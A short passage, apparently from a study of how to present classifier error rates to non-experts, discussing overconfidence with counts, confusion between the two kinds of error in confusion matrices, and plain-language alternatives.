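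| Warn that distance on the page does not measure robustness | Not tested |

Counts alone are probably not enough, because the tables in the first experiment also gave counts and non-experts were still overconfident with them. Nearly everyone who used a confusion matrix also mixed up the two kinds of error. A sentence such as "the classifier missed 20 of the 100 cancers" avoids the terms that caused this confusion, but it takes more space than a table cell. With five classes there are 20 kinds of error, so a designer would have to choose which ones to describe.
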